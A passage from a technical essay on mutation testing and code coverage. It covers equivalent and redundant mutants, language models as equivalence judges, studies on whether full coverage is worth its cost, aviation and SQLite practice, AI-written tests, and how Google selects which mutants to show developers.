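An optimising compiler can help prove that mutants are equivalent with much less computation. It translates a program into machine code and rewrites it into a faster form with the same behaviour, which often erases differences that have no effect. For instance, if a mutant changes "return a" to "return a++", the function still returns the old value of a. The compiler can drop the increase because the variable disappears when the function ends.

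Trivial compiler equivalence (TCE) compiles the original program and all the mutants, then compares the machine code. A mutant with the same machine code as the original is equivalent, and two mutants with the same machine code are duplicates. Programs with different machine code may still behave the same, so TCE misses some equivalent mutants. Marcozzi and colleagues cite a finding that it identifies about 30% of them.

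They also ran both tools on 1,579 mutants of a small program called replace. LClean found 103 equivalent mutants and TCE found 96, with 91 in common. The overlap was smaller for duplicates. LClean found 555 and TCE found 352, and together they found 693, or 44% of all the mutants. The comparison is slightly uneven because LClean checks whether a change makes a difference at the changed line, whereas TCE compares entire programs. In rare cases, two mutants that LClean calls duplicates could differ in their final output.

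TCE is far faster than LClean, and it needs little more than a compiler. But it only handles mutants, and it can't detect that one mutant subsumes another.

### Asking a language model

If TCE misses about 70% of equivalent mutants, someone still has to judge the mutants that remain. Researchers have recently tried using language models for this. They measure precision, the share of mutants flagged as equivalent that really are, and recall, the share of equivalent mutants that the model flags.

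Meta uses such a judge in a system that writes tests for its apps. A language model writes mutants that resemble past privacy bugs, then judges whether each one is equivalent to the original. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) checked 381 of the mutants by hand and found that 137 were equivalent. The judge's precision was 0.79 and its recall 0.47. Two simple steps that use no language model raised precision to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. One discards mutants whose text is identical to the original, and the other strips out comments that the model added. In 93 of the 381 mutants, the only change was a comment describing a bug that wasn't there, and such comments can mislead the judge.

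Foster and colleagues don't take the high figures as evidence that the model is good at judging equivalence. The mutants were easy, and a human assessor had to stop and think about only 10 of the 381. Mistakes also do little harm in this system. Engineers review only tests, and each test comes with a mutant that it kills, so an equivalent mutant that the model misses just wastes computing time.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) removes duplicate mutants but keeps equivalent ones, on the grounds that equivalence is undecidable and equivalent mutants are usually a negligible share. That share may be negligible for some generators, but it was not at Meta, where 36% of the hand-checked mutants were equivalent.

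Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*. They took 3,302 Java mutants and 1,088 C mutants already known to be equivalent or non-equivalent, trained models on half of them and tested on the other half. They also tried prompting models without this training.

| Judge | Java precision | Java recall | C precision | C recall |
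|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXCoder, trained on mutants | 94% | 82% | 86% | 92% |
| CodeT5+, trained on mutants | 89% | 83% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 67% | 54% | 55% | 51% |
| TCE, best version | 51% | 52% | 6% | 34% |

Each of these figures is the average of two scores, one for equivalent mutants and one for the others. A judge that always gave the same answer would therefore have a recall of 50%, and the 2023 version of GPT-4 in this test barely beats that. TCE's figures are very low because Shu and colleagues counted every mutant that failed to compile as a wrong answer, to reflect the conditions of real use. They are a poor measure of the method itself, because identical machine code is about the strongest evidence of equivalence there is. The trained models also had an advantage, because the data was split by mutant rather than by program, so the same few dozen programs supplied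 both the training and the test examples. The models might do worse on unfamiliar code.

Recent models do much better from a prompt alone. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) gave five models pairs of short Python programs that differed by one to five automatic changes, such as renaming a variable or swapping "and" with "or". Half of the pairs were equivalent. The best model, Qwen3-235B, judged 99.69% of the pairs correctly when it reasoned step by step and 85.73% when it answered immediately. The weakest, GPT-4.1-nano, judged 55.49% correctly, mostly because it labelled nearly every pair as different.

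Saghatchian and colleagues then gave the models only the pairs that were not equivalent and asked which change was responsible. Mistral-Small-24B, which had scored 94.71% on the first task, picked the right change in only 54.44% of cases. A model can therefore judge equivalence correctly for the wrong reason, and a tester who relied on its explanation to decide what to test would often look in the wrong place. The strongest models did well on this task too, with GPT-OSS-120B scoring 97.07%. But *SCRBench* consists of introductory exercises and has no case like the XStream mutant described earlier, where the reason for the equivalence lay in a different part of the program.

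Even a very accurate model can wrongly discard many killable mutants if it judges every mutant, so it makes sense to run the tests first and use the model only on the survivors. Suppose the model misjudges 0.31% of mutants, whether or not they are equivalent. If it judges every mutant the tool generates, and about 3% are equivalent, as in Kushigian and colleagues' study, then roughly 9% of the mutants it discards will be killable. If it judges only the mutants that survive the tests, and 45% of those are equivalent, as in Schuler and Zeller's study, the figure falls to about 0.4%. Survivors are probably harder to judge, though, so the real error rate would be higher.

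A judgement that a mutant is equivalent comes with no sign of whether it is wrong. In *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025), the researchers told a language model to keep writing tests even after it had flagged a mutant as equivalent. Some flags were right. For example, one mutant replaced a check that a length equals 0 with a check that it is at most 0, which makes no difference because a length is never negative. But when the researchers ran all the generated tests against all the mutants, the tests killed 599 of the flagged mutants and left 742 alive. At least about 45% of the flags were therefore wrong, which would have gone unnoticed if the model had stopped writing tests after flagging a mutant.

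A test that kills a mutant shows that it is not equivalent to the original program, while a proof of equivalence or identical machine code shows that it is. A model's prediction proves neither, but a tester can use it to decide which surviving mutants to examine last. Deleting objectives based on that prediction is riskier, because wrongly deleting a feasible objective hides a missing test, while keeping an infeasible one only wastes some effort.

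### Redundant branches

Redundancy among branches is easier to find, because much of it follows from the shape of the program. Suppose that the cinema charges more on weekend evenings:

```
if evening
    if weekend
        price = price + 3
    else
        price = price + 2
```

The example has four branches. Any test that takes either inner branch must first take the branch where "evening" is true, so that branch needs no test of its own. A test on a weekday evening covers two of the four branches, or 50%. With the redundant branch removed, the same test covers one of three, or 33%.

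In 1987, Takeshi Chusho called the branches that remain after this kind of pruning "essential branches" and proposed counting only them, so that redundant branches would stop inflating the score. Marré and Bertolino (2003), in *Using Spanning Sets for Coverage Testing*, extended the idea to other criteria based on control flow and data flow. They define a spanning set as a smallest possible subset of the objectives such that any suite covering the subset covers the whole list. In the triangle example, objectives 1 and 6 form a spanning set. A spanning set also helps testers estimate how many tests full coverage will need.

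Methods of this kind usually work on the flow graph, a map of which piece of code can follow which. They are quick, but the graph doesn't include the values of variables. Marcozzi and colleagues object that such methods produce many false positives and can't deal with infeasible objectives.

### Dominator mutants

Mutants are far more redundant than branches, and the shape of the program explains less of it. Researchers therefore often start from results, by running a set of tests on every mutant and recording which tests kill which. Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants*, give an example with ten mutants and four tests. With the mutants renamed A to J, the results are:

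| Mutants | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | killed | | | |
| C | | | killed | |
| D | | | | killed |
| E | killed | | | killed |
| F, G | killed | | killed | |
| H, I | killed | killed | killed | killed |
| J | | | | |

One mutant subsumes another if some test kills the first and every test that kills the first also kills the second. The only test that kills C is test 3, which also kills F, G, H and I, so C subsumes those four. Drawing an arrow from each mutant to the ones it subsumes, and leaving out arrows that follow from others, gives a subsumption graph:

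```
   [ C ]        [ A, B ]        [ D ]        ( J )
        \       /      \       /
         v     v        v     v
        [ F, G ]         [ E ]
               \         /
                v       v
                [ H, I ]
```

Mutants in the same box are indistinguishable, since exactly the same tests kill them. The boxes with no arrow pointing at them hold the dominator mutants, which no other mutant subsumes. A tester needs to kill only C, D and either A or B, because any suite that kills these three also kills E, F, G, H and I. J is separate because no test kills it. It may be equivalent, or the right test may be missing.

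The dominator score is the share of the dominator mutants that a suite kills, counting one from each box. Test 1 alone kills seven of the nine killable mutants, for a mutation score of 78%, but only one of the three dominators, for a dominator score of 33%. Tests 3 and 4 together also kill seven of the nine, but they kill two of the three dominators. Two suites with the same mutation score can therefore differ quite a lot in how close they are to killing all the killable mutants.

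The accuracy of a graph like this depends on the tests used to build it. Kurtz, Ammann and Offutt (2015), in *Static Analysis of Mutant Subsumption*, worked out the true relationships by hand, with help from a solver, for a function of fewer than 20 lines that counts the days between two dates. It had 173 mutants, of which 145 were killable and 15 were dominators. A graph built from 90 tests that killed all 145 showed 25 dominators instead of 15, because the tests did not distinguish some of the mutants from one another.

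The method is also somewhat circular, as they point out, because killing every mutant to learn which ones to kill saves no effort. They tried to avoid this by analysing the code with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols such as "month" instead of numbers and collects the conditions for each result. This analysis alone could show only 42 of the 145 mutants to be killable. Symbolic execution worked better for generating tests. Its 335 tests killed 142 mutants, and the resulting graph identified 11 of the 15 dominators with no false ones.

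Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mutant Reduction Based on Dominance Relation for Weak Mutation Testing*, represent mutants as branches in the program. For a mutant that changes a + b to a * b, they insert a branch that runs only if the two expressions differ in value. Covering the branch is then equivalent to weakly killing the mutant, and they can drop every branch that another one makes unnecessary. This removed over 80% of the mutants on average in ten benchmark programs and six classes from open-source projects, though part of the analysis was manual.

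### Selective mutation and inflated scores

The oldest way to cut the number of mutants is to generate fewer. In selective mutation, the tool makes only a few kinds of change, and the tester hopes that tests which kill these mutants will also kill the rest. Offutt, Lee and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Determination of Sufficient Mutation Operators*, tested this on ten small Fortran programs with a tool that could make 22 kinds of change. They kept five, which replace arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, insert unary operators, and insert absolute values. This cut the number of mutants by 78%, and test suites that killed all the killable mutants of these five kinds also killed 99.5% of the killable mutants of all 22. The five became a standard choice.

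Kurtz and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016, this time measuring the dominator score. They used seven small C programs and a tool that makes many more kinds of change. It produced an average of 4,850 mutants per program, of which only 41 were dominators. Test suites built from the five standard kinds of change again had mutation scores above 0.90, but their dominator scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.79.

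The old result was true but much less reassuring than it looked, because a high score mainly reflects how easy most mutants are to kill. Almost any sensible test suite will kill most of them.

Kurtz and colleagues then tried all 489,405 combinations of up to four kinds of change to find a better choice. Many beat the standard five on a particular program, but none did reliably well on all seven. A wider search found a set of nine that matched the standard five's average dominator score with less than half the work, but still no set that did well on every program. Choosing 5% of the mutants at random did about as well as the standard five. They conclude that testers should select mutants to suit the program, but leave open how. The programs were all under 520 lines, and the dominators came from at most 512 tests per program, so the scores are approximate. The negative result is more reliable,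 because a selection rule meant to work everywhere already fails on small examples.

Subsumed mutants can also distort research results. In a large study, Papadakis and colleagues (2016) showed that an experiment comparing testing methods can reach a different conclusion once the researchers account for these mutants. According to Kurtz (2016), in *On the Utility of Dominator Mutants for Mutation Testing*, they judged 68% of recent research papers to be vulnerable to this effect. Kurtz also describes how, as a tester builds a suite, the mutation score climbs quickly to nearly 1 and then rises slowly, although much of the work remains. The dominator score rises more evenly and gives a better idea of progress, but nobody can calculate it until the testing is finished.

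Redundancy distorts the score far more than it adds to the work. Kurtz and colleagues simulated a tester who repeatedly picks a surviving mutant at random and either writes a test that kills it or recognises it as equivalent. Adding 50 redundant mutants for every dominator increased the number of tests by only 20%, because most new tests kill many redundant mutants along the way. Equivalent mutants increased the work in direct proportion to their number, since each needs its own judgement. (The simulation assumes that judging a mutant takes as much effort as writing a test.)

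LClean removed 21,595 redundant objectives, which mostly makes the ratio more accurate. Removing the 3,167 infeasible ones probably saves testers more time, and finding them took only a tenth of the computing time.

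## Is the last part of full coverage worth its cost?

Suppose a team has removed every objective it can prove impossible or redundant, its tests meet 90% of the rest, and some input can meet each of the remaining 10%. Whether the team should aim for 100% depends on how much work the extra tests take and how many faults they find. Researchers have measured both, but their results seem to conflict, partly because few of them looked closely at test suites with more than 90% coverage.

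### Why each step costs more

Full coverage can be hard to reach even with tests that check nothing. Programmers often say that it's easy to get 100% by writing tests that call every function and ignore any crash. In November 2025, Mark Seemann tried this on his blog, blog.ploeh.dk, with a function that looks up a restaurant booking in a database. The test reached 18% coverage and then crashed because it had no database to connect to. Executing the rest requires a running database with the right tables, and the branch that returns a booking also requires a row whose identifier the tester knows. Setting this up is most of the work of writing an honest test. Code that nobody has covered yet is often easy to run once the right conditions exist, but those conditions are awkward to set up.

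In *Test Coverage and Post-Verification Defects* (2009), Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong studied two industrial projects, Windows Vista and a call-centre system. In both, higher coverage was associated with fewer problems reported by users, but the decrease was roughly linear while the testing effort grew exponentially with coverage. They concluded that the best level of coverage for most projects is well short of 100%.

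Suppose that effort doubles with every ten points of coverage, while each ten points prevents the same number of failures. Going from 90% to 100% then takes about as much effort as everything up to 90%, but prevents no more failures than any other ten points. More coverage stops being worthwhile when the next point costs more than the failures it would prevent. If each failure were ten times as expensive, that threshold would rise by about 33 points, because ten is about 2^3.3 and each doubling corresponds to ten points. A project that should otherwise stop at 60% would then do better to reach 93%. The same effort curve can therefore justify quite different levels of coverage, depending on how much harm a failure does.

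Automated testing also takes more and more computation as coverage grows. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated, partly random inputs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, ran fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time, but finding a steadily growing number of new bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines. The pattern for coverage was similar. This can happen when, for example, one random input in ten meets the first objective, one in a hundred the second and one in a thousand the third. Each new objective then takes about ten times as many inputs as the one before.

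### What a target does to the tests

The next objection is about how people respond to a required coverage figure. Martin Fowler writes in *Test Coverage* (2012) that a high figure is too easy to reach with poor tests, and that chasing it produces many tests for things that rarely go wrong. He would expect thoughtful testing to produce coverage in the upper 80s or 90s, and would be suspicious of anything like 100%. Seemann's experiment shows that "too easy" is an exaggeration for code that depends on a database, but Seemann still thinks coverage is useless as a target because of how people respond to incentives.

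Fowler takes part of his argument from Brian Marick, a testing consultant who wrote *How to Misuse Code Coverage* in the late 1990s. Marick argued that a weakness coverage can detect is probably a sign of others it can't. Suppose a coverage report shows that no test takes the branch for a full disk. The tester may have forgotten that branch, but may also never have thought about disk errors. Someone who treats the gap as a clue will think about disk errors in general and perhaps write five tests, while someone who needs full coverage will write one test that takes the branch, which removes the clue from the report. *Flaws in coverage measurement*, by Ned Batchelder, quotes Marick's summary that coverage tools help only "if they're used to enhance thought, not replace it".

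Meeting a target also does nothing about missing code, a limit of coverage mentioned earlier. Google's testing blog gives this example:

```
error_code = FunctionCall()
// returns kFatalError, kRecoverableError or kSuccess
if error_code == kFatalError
    handle the error and exit
else
    assume the call succeeded
```

The function can return three values, but the code handles only two. If it returns kRecoverableError, the program carries on as if nothing had gone wrong. One test with kFatalError and one with kSuccess give 100% statement, branch and path coverage, since there are only two paths through the code. A test with kRecoverableError would expose the fault, but it adds no coverage, so a tool that keeps only tests that increase coverage would discard it. A tester would find the case by reading the comment that lists the return values.

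The last tenth of coverage is still worth something despite such faults, but setting up rare branches takes time that testers could spend reading the specification for missing cases.

### Do the last few objectives find more faults?

The best evidence for aiming at full coverage comes from older experiments. In *Experiments on the Effectiveness of Dataflow- and Controlflow-Based Test Adequacy Criteria*, Hutchins, Foster and colleagues (1994) used seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines. Ten people planted faults in them, one per copy, trying to imitate mistakes they had seen in their own experience, and the study used 130 of these faults. Testers wrote between about 1,000 and 5,500 tests for each program, so that at least 30 different tests met each feasible objective. The researchers then built test suites by drawing tests at random and keeping only those that raised coverage. They made about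 5,000 suites for each fault under each of two criteria, a data flow criterion and a form of branch coverage that also counts the outcomes of individual conditions.

For 24 of the faults, neither kind of suite had much chance of detecting the fault. The table gives the averages for the branch criterion over the other 106.

| Branch coverage of the suite | Average number of tests | Chance of detecting the fault | Advantage over random suites of the same size |
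|---|---|---|---|
| 91–93% | 7.6 | 28% | 40% |
| 93–95% | 8.5 | 31% | 48% |
| 95–97% | 9.7 | 35% | 50% |
| 97–99% | 11.2 | 41% | 68% |
| 99–100% | 12.6 | 46% | 75% |

The chance of detecting a fault rises with coverage, and so does the advantage over random suites. Part of the rise comes from having more tests, but the extra tests added nearly as much per test as the earlier ones. The first 7.6 tests gave a 28% chance of detection, or 3.7 points each, and the next five added 18 points, or 3.6 each. Later tests normally add less, because earlier tests have already found many of the easy-to-find faults. For data flow coverage, the later tests added more than the earlier ones. Suites at 91–93% coverage had 7.9 tests and a 20% chance of detection, while those at 99–100% had 17.4 tests and a 51% chance. That is 2.5 points per test for the first 7.9 tests and 3.3 points for each test after that.

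A second result supports using gaps in coverage as a guide. The testers first wrote tests from their understanding of each program, then added more to fill the gaps. For 73 of the 130 faults, the added tests were more than twice as likely as the original ones to detect the fault.

Hutchins and colleagues still conclude that low coverage is a good sign of inadequate testing, but that high coverage, even 100%, is not a good sign of adequate testing. Among the 25 faults best suited to branch coverage, a suite with full branch coverage detected some only 17% of the time and others 99%. For nine faults, suites built to raise coverage did worse than random ones.

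All the tests in the experiment already existed, so the last one took no more effort than the first, whereas Mockus and colleagues found that in industry the last tests take more. The experimenters also discarded more than 55 planted faults because too few tests detected them, and more than 113 because too many did. The rates therefore describe only faults that were moderately hard to detect.

Frankl and Iakounenko (1998), in *Further Empirical Studies of Test Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern in a larger program from the European Space Agency, with about 5,900 executable lines of C. They put real faults back into the program one at a time. Test suites with higher coverage found more of these faults, but the improvement was small until coverage was high.

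### The dispute over suite size

The study people cite most often against coverage targets is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* by Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014). They suspected that coverage looks useful only because suites with high coverage contain more tests. They took five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with 628 to 7,947 tests written by its developers. From each program's tests they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on, up to 3,000 where there were enough), 31,000 in all. For each suite they measured statement coverage, branch coverage and the coverage of combinations of conditions, and counted how many mutants it killed.

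They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely a ranking of test suites by coverage matches a ranking by effectiveness. If there are no ties, τ is the share of all pairs of suites in which the one with higher coverage is also more effective, minus the share in which it is less effective. A τ of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, and 0 means that the suite with higher coverage is less effective as often as it is more effective.

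*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* reports a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.79 to 0.95 between coverage and the share of all mutants killed when suite size is ignored. The correlation always fell when only suites of the same size were compared. It fell to about zero for Joda Time, a date library. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size. The choice of coverage criterion made almost no difference. The paper concludes that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but should not be a quality target. In the lecture slides *Coverage Metrics*, Holmes tells students that more testing is better than artificially broad testing.

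Some of the lowest correlations come from a second measure of effectiveness, which divides the number of mutants a suite kills by the number in the code it executes. Suppose suite A covers 50% of the code and kills 80% of the mutants there, while suite B covers 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly, A kills 40% of all mutants and B kills 42%, so B scores higher on the first measure and A on the second. The second measure removes most of the benefit of covering more code, so a low correlation mainly shows that suites which run more code don't check it more thoroughly. The first measure is the better guide to whether wider coverage finds more faults, and its correlations at fixed suite size were generally moderate.

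A moderate correlation between coverage and suite quality may be enough to justify using coverage. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, point out that with a τ of about 0.3, the suite with higher coverage is roughly twice as likely to be better as to be worse. They would accept that as grounds for using coverage if it holds across many programs and isn't a side effect of suite size. Their main worry is that nearly all the recent studies use mutants in place of real faults. Tools generate mutants for almost every statement, and a test must execute a statement to kill its mutants, so the method itself partly produces the link between statement coverage and mutation scores. Real faults may be distributed quite differently. Even if coverage predicts mutation scores and mutation scores predict faults, coverage may predict faults only weakly.

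Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, criticize the method of comparing random test suites of the same size. Developers don't choose a number of tests and then pick them at random. Random suites of 30 tests differ in coverage only by chance, whereas a developer who looks at a coverage report writes tests that raise it. Fixing the size can also hide part of the effect under study. If a developer writes tests to increase coverage, the suite grows and finds more faults as a result, so part of the benefit of pursuing coverage comes from that growth. The correlations fit both this account and one in which size is a confounder, so they cannot show which is right.

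Chen and colleagues also point out that the ordinary correlation coefficient cannot reach 1 when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a suite detects a particular fault. Its maximum is about 0.8 if half the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 if 90% do. In their example, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect a fault. A random tenth of the tests contains at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, so the maximum is 0.56, and a reader could mistake a near-perfect relationship for a modest one. This limit undermines an experiment by Papadakis and colleagues (2018), who compared mutation scores with detection of real faults at fixed suite sizes. It doesn't apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who compared two graded measures. The objections about random selection and what to hold constant apply to both studies.

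Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 231 real faults from Java programs. They picked tests at random from the developers' tests, kept each one only if it met a new objective, and repeated this 100 times per fault. Suites built to raise coverage detected the faults more often than random suites of the same size, at every size. They also did at least as well as suites built to kill mutants, until there was no more coverage to gain. After that point, choosing further tests to kill mutants worked better than adding random tests or building a second coverage suite from scratch alongside the first.

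Inozemtseva and Holmes show that coverage is a poor guide to which of two suites of the same size is better. This doesn't show that filling a gap in coverage is a poor way to choose the next test, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it is a good one. Neither study settles whether covering the last tenth is worth the effort. The complete developer suites that Inozemtseva and Holmes sampled from had statement coverage between 27% and 91%, so their random subsets rarely came near the range where Hutchins and colleagues saw the benefit rise. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge this, but reply that a relationship that appears only above 90% is no use to most developers, because most never reach that level. Chen and colleagues used only existing tests, so their suites' coverage stopped at what those tests reached, and no effort went into writing new ones.

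Chen and colleagues also tried removing tests from suites. When they kept only enough tests to preserve coverage, the suites lost a substantial part of their ability to detect faults. When they preserved the mutation score instead, most suites kept that ability. Pruning that preserves only coverage removes tests like the one for kRecoverableError in Google's example.

Field data doesn't rely on mutants or random test suites, but it is hard to interpret. *Impact of Coverage on Bug Density* (2017) reports on SAP HANA, a large commercial database system. In 70 of 72 periods, the covered code had fewer bugs than if bugs were spread evenly over all the code. However, Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017) studied 100 open-source Java projects and found no useful correlation between coverage and bugs reported after release. Uncovered code may also differ in other ways. For example, it may be harder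 to test because it is more complicated. The SAP study compares covered code with uncovered code, so it supports covering more code but doesn't show how much coverage is enough.

### Where 100% is a requirement

Some projects must reach 100% coverage. DO-178C, the current aviation guidance, requires statement coverage for software whose failure would have major effects, adds branch coverage for the next level up, and MC/DC for level A, the most critical. NASA requires 100% MC/DC for its safety-critical components, and the European Space Agency requires MC/DC for its most critical category.

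Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily improving quality, but their evidence for this is thin. They measured coverage of all combinations of conditions, a stricter criterion than MC/DC, and the developers' complete test suites reached only 9% to 70%. Aviation developers must meet every MC/DC objective or explain why they haven't, and the experiment included no test suites comparable to theirs.

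The explanations are what make 100% possible. Engineers first add any missing tests and requirements, then deal with the code that remains uncovered:

- If the code is dead, meaning that it serves no requirement and can never run, they remove it.
- If the code is deactivated, they show that it cannot run by accident. Deactivated code is there on purpose but has no use in this configuration, such as support for an engine that this aircraft doesn't have.

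They may also justify defensive checks. Suppose that tests meet 985 of a program's 1,000 objectives, and that nine of the rest belong to deactivated code and six to defensive checks. The measured ratio is 98.5%, but the analysis is complete because someone has accounted for every objective. A rule that required 98% would accept the same program without anyone looking at the fifteen exceptions, one of which might be due to a missing test.

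Test objectives also need to be defined carefully. A programmer could move a complicated condition out of an "if" and into a variable, so that the "if" tests only that variable. A tool that looks only at the expressions inside "if" statements would then require fewer tests, though the program does the same thing. Under the aviation definition, any true-or-false expression is a decision, including one stored in a variable, so moving the condition does not reduce the number of tests required.

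SQLite, a small database engine built into phones and web browsers, reaches 100% coverage although no regulator requires it. In *How SQLite Is Tested*, its developers report full branch coverage and full MC/DC for the core library in its default configuration, excluding extensions such as full-text search. They put the test code at about 590 times the size of the library.

They deal with defensive checks by marking them in the source. The price check in the ticket function, which can never succeed, would become "if NEVER(price < 0)". The marker has three meanings:

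1. In the version for debugging, the program stops with an error if the condition ever turns out to be true.
2. In the version for measuring coverage, the marker becomes the constant "false", so the compiler produces no branch and the tool has nothing to count.
3. In the released version, the check works normally, in case the developers were wrong.

A matching marker, ALWAYS, is for conditions that should always be true. Other markers add objectives that branch coverage lacks, such as testing the exact boundary in a comparison, which is why the ticket function needed a test with age 18.

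SQLite's developers go beyond coverage with a script that changes the compiled program's branch instructions one at a time, so that each either always jumps or never does, and checks that some test fails. Some branches only make the program faster, so changing them produces equivalent mutants. The developers label these branches in the source so that the script skips them.

Even so, fuzzing has found bugs in SQLite that its tests had missed. The developers describe a tension between the two methods, because MC/DC discourages the defensive code that protects a program against malformed inputs from fuzzers and attackers. Such code contains unreachable branches, which are a nuisance to cover. The developers find full coverage very effective at preventing new faults when they change the code, but laborious and probably not cost-effective for a typical application. They think it is justified for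 SQLite because so many other programs depend on the library, and because a database can save the results of a mistake in its users' files. This fits the arithmetic from Mockus and colleagues' two curves, in which more expensive failures justify higher coverage.

### When a model writes the tests

Language models can now write tests in seconds, which reduces the work of meeting the last test objectives, but someone still has to decide whether each test is right. In trials of Foster and colleagues' system at Meta, described earlier, engineers accepted 73% of the tests it offered.

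Suppose that a developer needs 20 minutes to write a test and a colleague needs 5 minutes to review it. If a model writes the tests instead, using no developer time, and reviewers reject 27% of them, each accepted test takes about 7 minutes of work rather than 25. On the earlier assumption that effort doubles with every ten points of coverage, the same proportional saving on every test would raise the best stopping point by roughly 19 points, so a team that used to stop at 75% could now justify 94%. A faster model would not raise it further, because nearly all the remaining time is spent on review. Tests for the last objectives may also take longer than average to review, since they tend to involve elaborate set-ups like Seemann's database.

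Some teams now argue for 100% coverage on different grounds. In *AI Is Forcing Us to Write Good Code* (2025), Steve Krenzel of the software company Logic explains that his team uses AI agents to write much of its code and requires full coverage, mainly so that the agent has checked the behaviour of every line it wrote. If the team accepted 95%, someone would have to judge whether each uncovered line matters and whether it was already uncovered before the latest change. With full coverage as the rule, any uncovered line is new, so the coverage report becomes a list of work for the agent to finish. The benefit is a clearer report, much like the aviation practice of accounting for every gap, and it doesn't depend on the last few tests finding many faults. But Krenzel describes his team's experience and doesn't measure how many faults the policy prevents.

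The old objection to coverage targets is stronger here, because an agent told to reach 100% can produce hundreds of tests that execute the code and check very little. A mutation score would expose those tests, but not tests whose expected results are wrong. Models that write tests from the code are prone to this mistake, as Hayhurst and colleagues warned that people are. In Google's example, a model might well write a test for the third return value. But if it based the expected result on the code's current behaviour, the test would require the program to treat a recoverable error as a success. The test would pass until a developer fixed the fault, and then it would fail.

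## How do developers choose which objectives to pursue?

A team that stops short of 100% has to choose which of the remaining objectives to test. Google has described in detail how it does this for mutants, which form the longest list of objectives in most programs. Petrović and colleagues, whose account of Google's system supplied the kinds of mutation used for the ticket function, sampled 5,000 code changes and generated every mutant they could. The median change produced 820 mutants. If one in eight survives the tests, the overall rate in Google's data, the developer has about a hundred to judge. At five minutes each, that would take a full day for every change.

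### Killable mutants that deserve no test

Many of those hundred mutants would not be worth killing even if none were equivalent. For example, a Java programmer can reserve room for 64 items when creating an ArrayList. A mutant that changes 64 to 16 gives the same results, because the list grows when it fills up. A tester could kill it by checking the list's capacity or memory use, but that test would require a specific number that the specification leaves open, and it would fail whenever a programmer chose a better one.

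Petrović and colleagues call such a mutant unproductive. A productive mutant leads a developer to write a useful test or improve the code. Being killable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mutant to be productive. If deleting a condition never changes the result, the mutant is equivalent and can't be killed, but the developer may learn from it that the condition is redundant and should be removed. When Google first showed developers a sample of mutants, the developers classed 85% as unproductive. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing*, an earlier account covering 1.9 million changes and more than 30,000 developers, concludes that a full mutation score is neither practical nor desirable.

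Nobody can prove that a mutant is productive, so Google relies on feedback from the developers who see it. During code review, when other developers read a proposed change before it joins the shared code, the system shows each mutant beside the line it alters. A reviewer can click "Please fix", which requires the author to respond, and either the reviewer or the author can click "Not useful".

### How Google narrows the list

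The system mutates only lines that the developer has just added or changed and that at least one test executes. The developer therefore sees a short list of mutants in code they are already thinking about. Mutants on uncovered lines would all survive, and the coverage report already marks those lines. Similarly, if the tests reach an "if" but never enter its body, the system does not mutate the condition, because a test that enters the body should come first.

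Next, the system skips "arid" code, where mutants are nearly always unproductive. It parses the program into a tree whose nodes are statements and expressions. A simple node, such as a function call, has no body, while a compound node, such as a loop, contains other nodes. The rule for whether a node N is arid is recursive:

```
if N is simple:    arid(N) = expert(N)
if N is compound:  arid(N) = 1 if every part of N is arid, otherwise 0
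```

Here expert(N) stands for a collection of more than a hundred handwritten rules, which give 1 for code that developers don't want to test. Suppose a developer adds these lines:

```
for each order
    log(order)
    for each ticket in order
        log(ticket)
```

Both calls to "log" are arid under the handwritten rules, because they only write messages for people to read later. The inner loop does nothing else, so it is arid too, which makes the outer loop arid as well. If the developer changes the inner loop to also add the ticket's price to a total, neither loop is arid any more, but the calls to "log" still are.

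The handwritten rules come from the "Not useful" clicks, with the team running the system adding a rule when it decides that a whole class of mutants is pointless. The biggest gains came from early rules for logging, time (such as pauses and network deadlines) and configuration settings. Other rules catch equivalent mutants. For instance, if a mutant removes the lookup of saved results, the program recalculates them and gives the same answers more slowly.

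The system then makes at most one mutant per line, trying five kinds of change in order until one fits. The order depends on how often each kind's mutants survived in similar code and how often developers found them productive. To measure similarity, the system describes the code around a line as a collection of triples, each made up of two nearby nodes and their closest common ancestor in the tree. The similarity of two places is the number of triples they share divided by the number found in either. In practice the system compares short fingerprints of these collections, because the full calculation is too slow. The triples leave out variable names, so a comparison inside an "if" inside a loop resembles every other comparison in that position.

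Google uses four of the five standard kinds of change from Offutt's experiment. It dropped the fifth, inserting absolute values, because the mutants mostly affected times and counts that are never negative. It removes statements instead, which produces 68% of its mutants.

Finally, the system runs the tests and shows a random selection of the surviving mutants, at most seven per changed file. Petrović and colleagues chose seven from experience, because developers given too many mutants to read may stop using the tool.

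Suppose a developer has just added "or member" to line 3 of the ticket function, and the three MC/DC tests are in place. Those tests kill nine of the ten mutants on line 3 but not "age <= 18". The system saves work by making only one of the ten. Unless it picks "age <= 18", the reviewer sees no surviving mutant and does not notice that a test for an 18-year-old is missing.

### Results at Google

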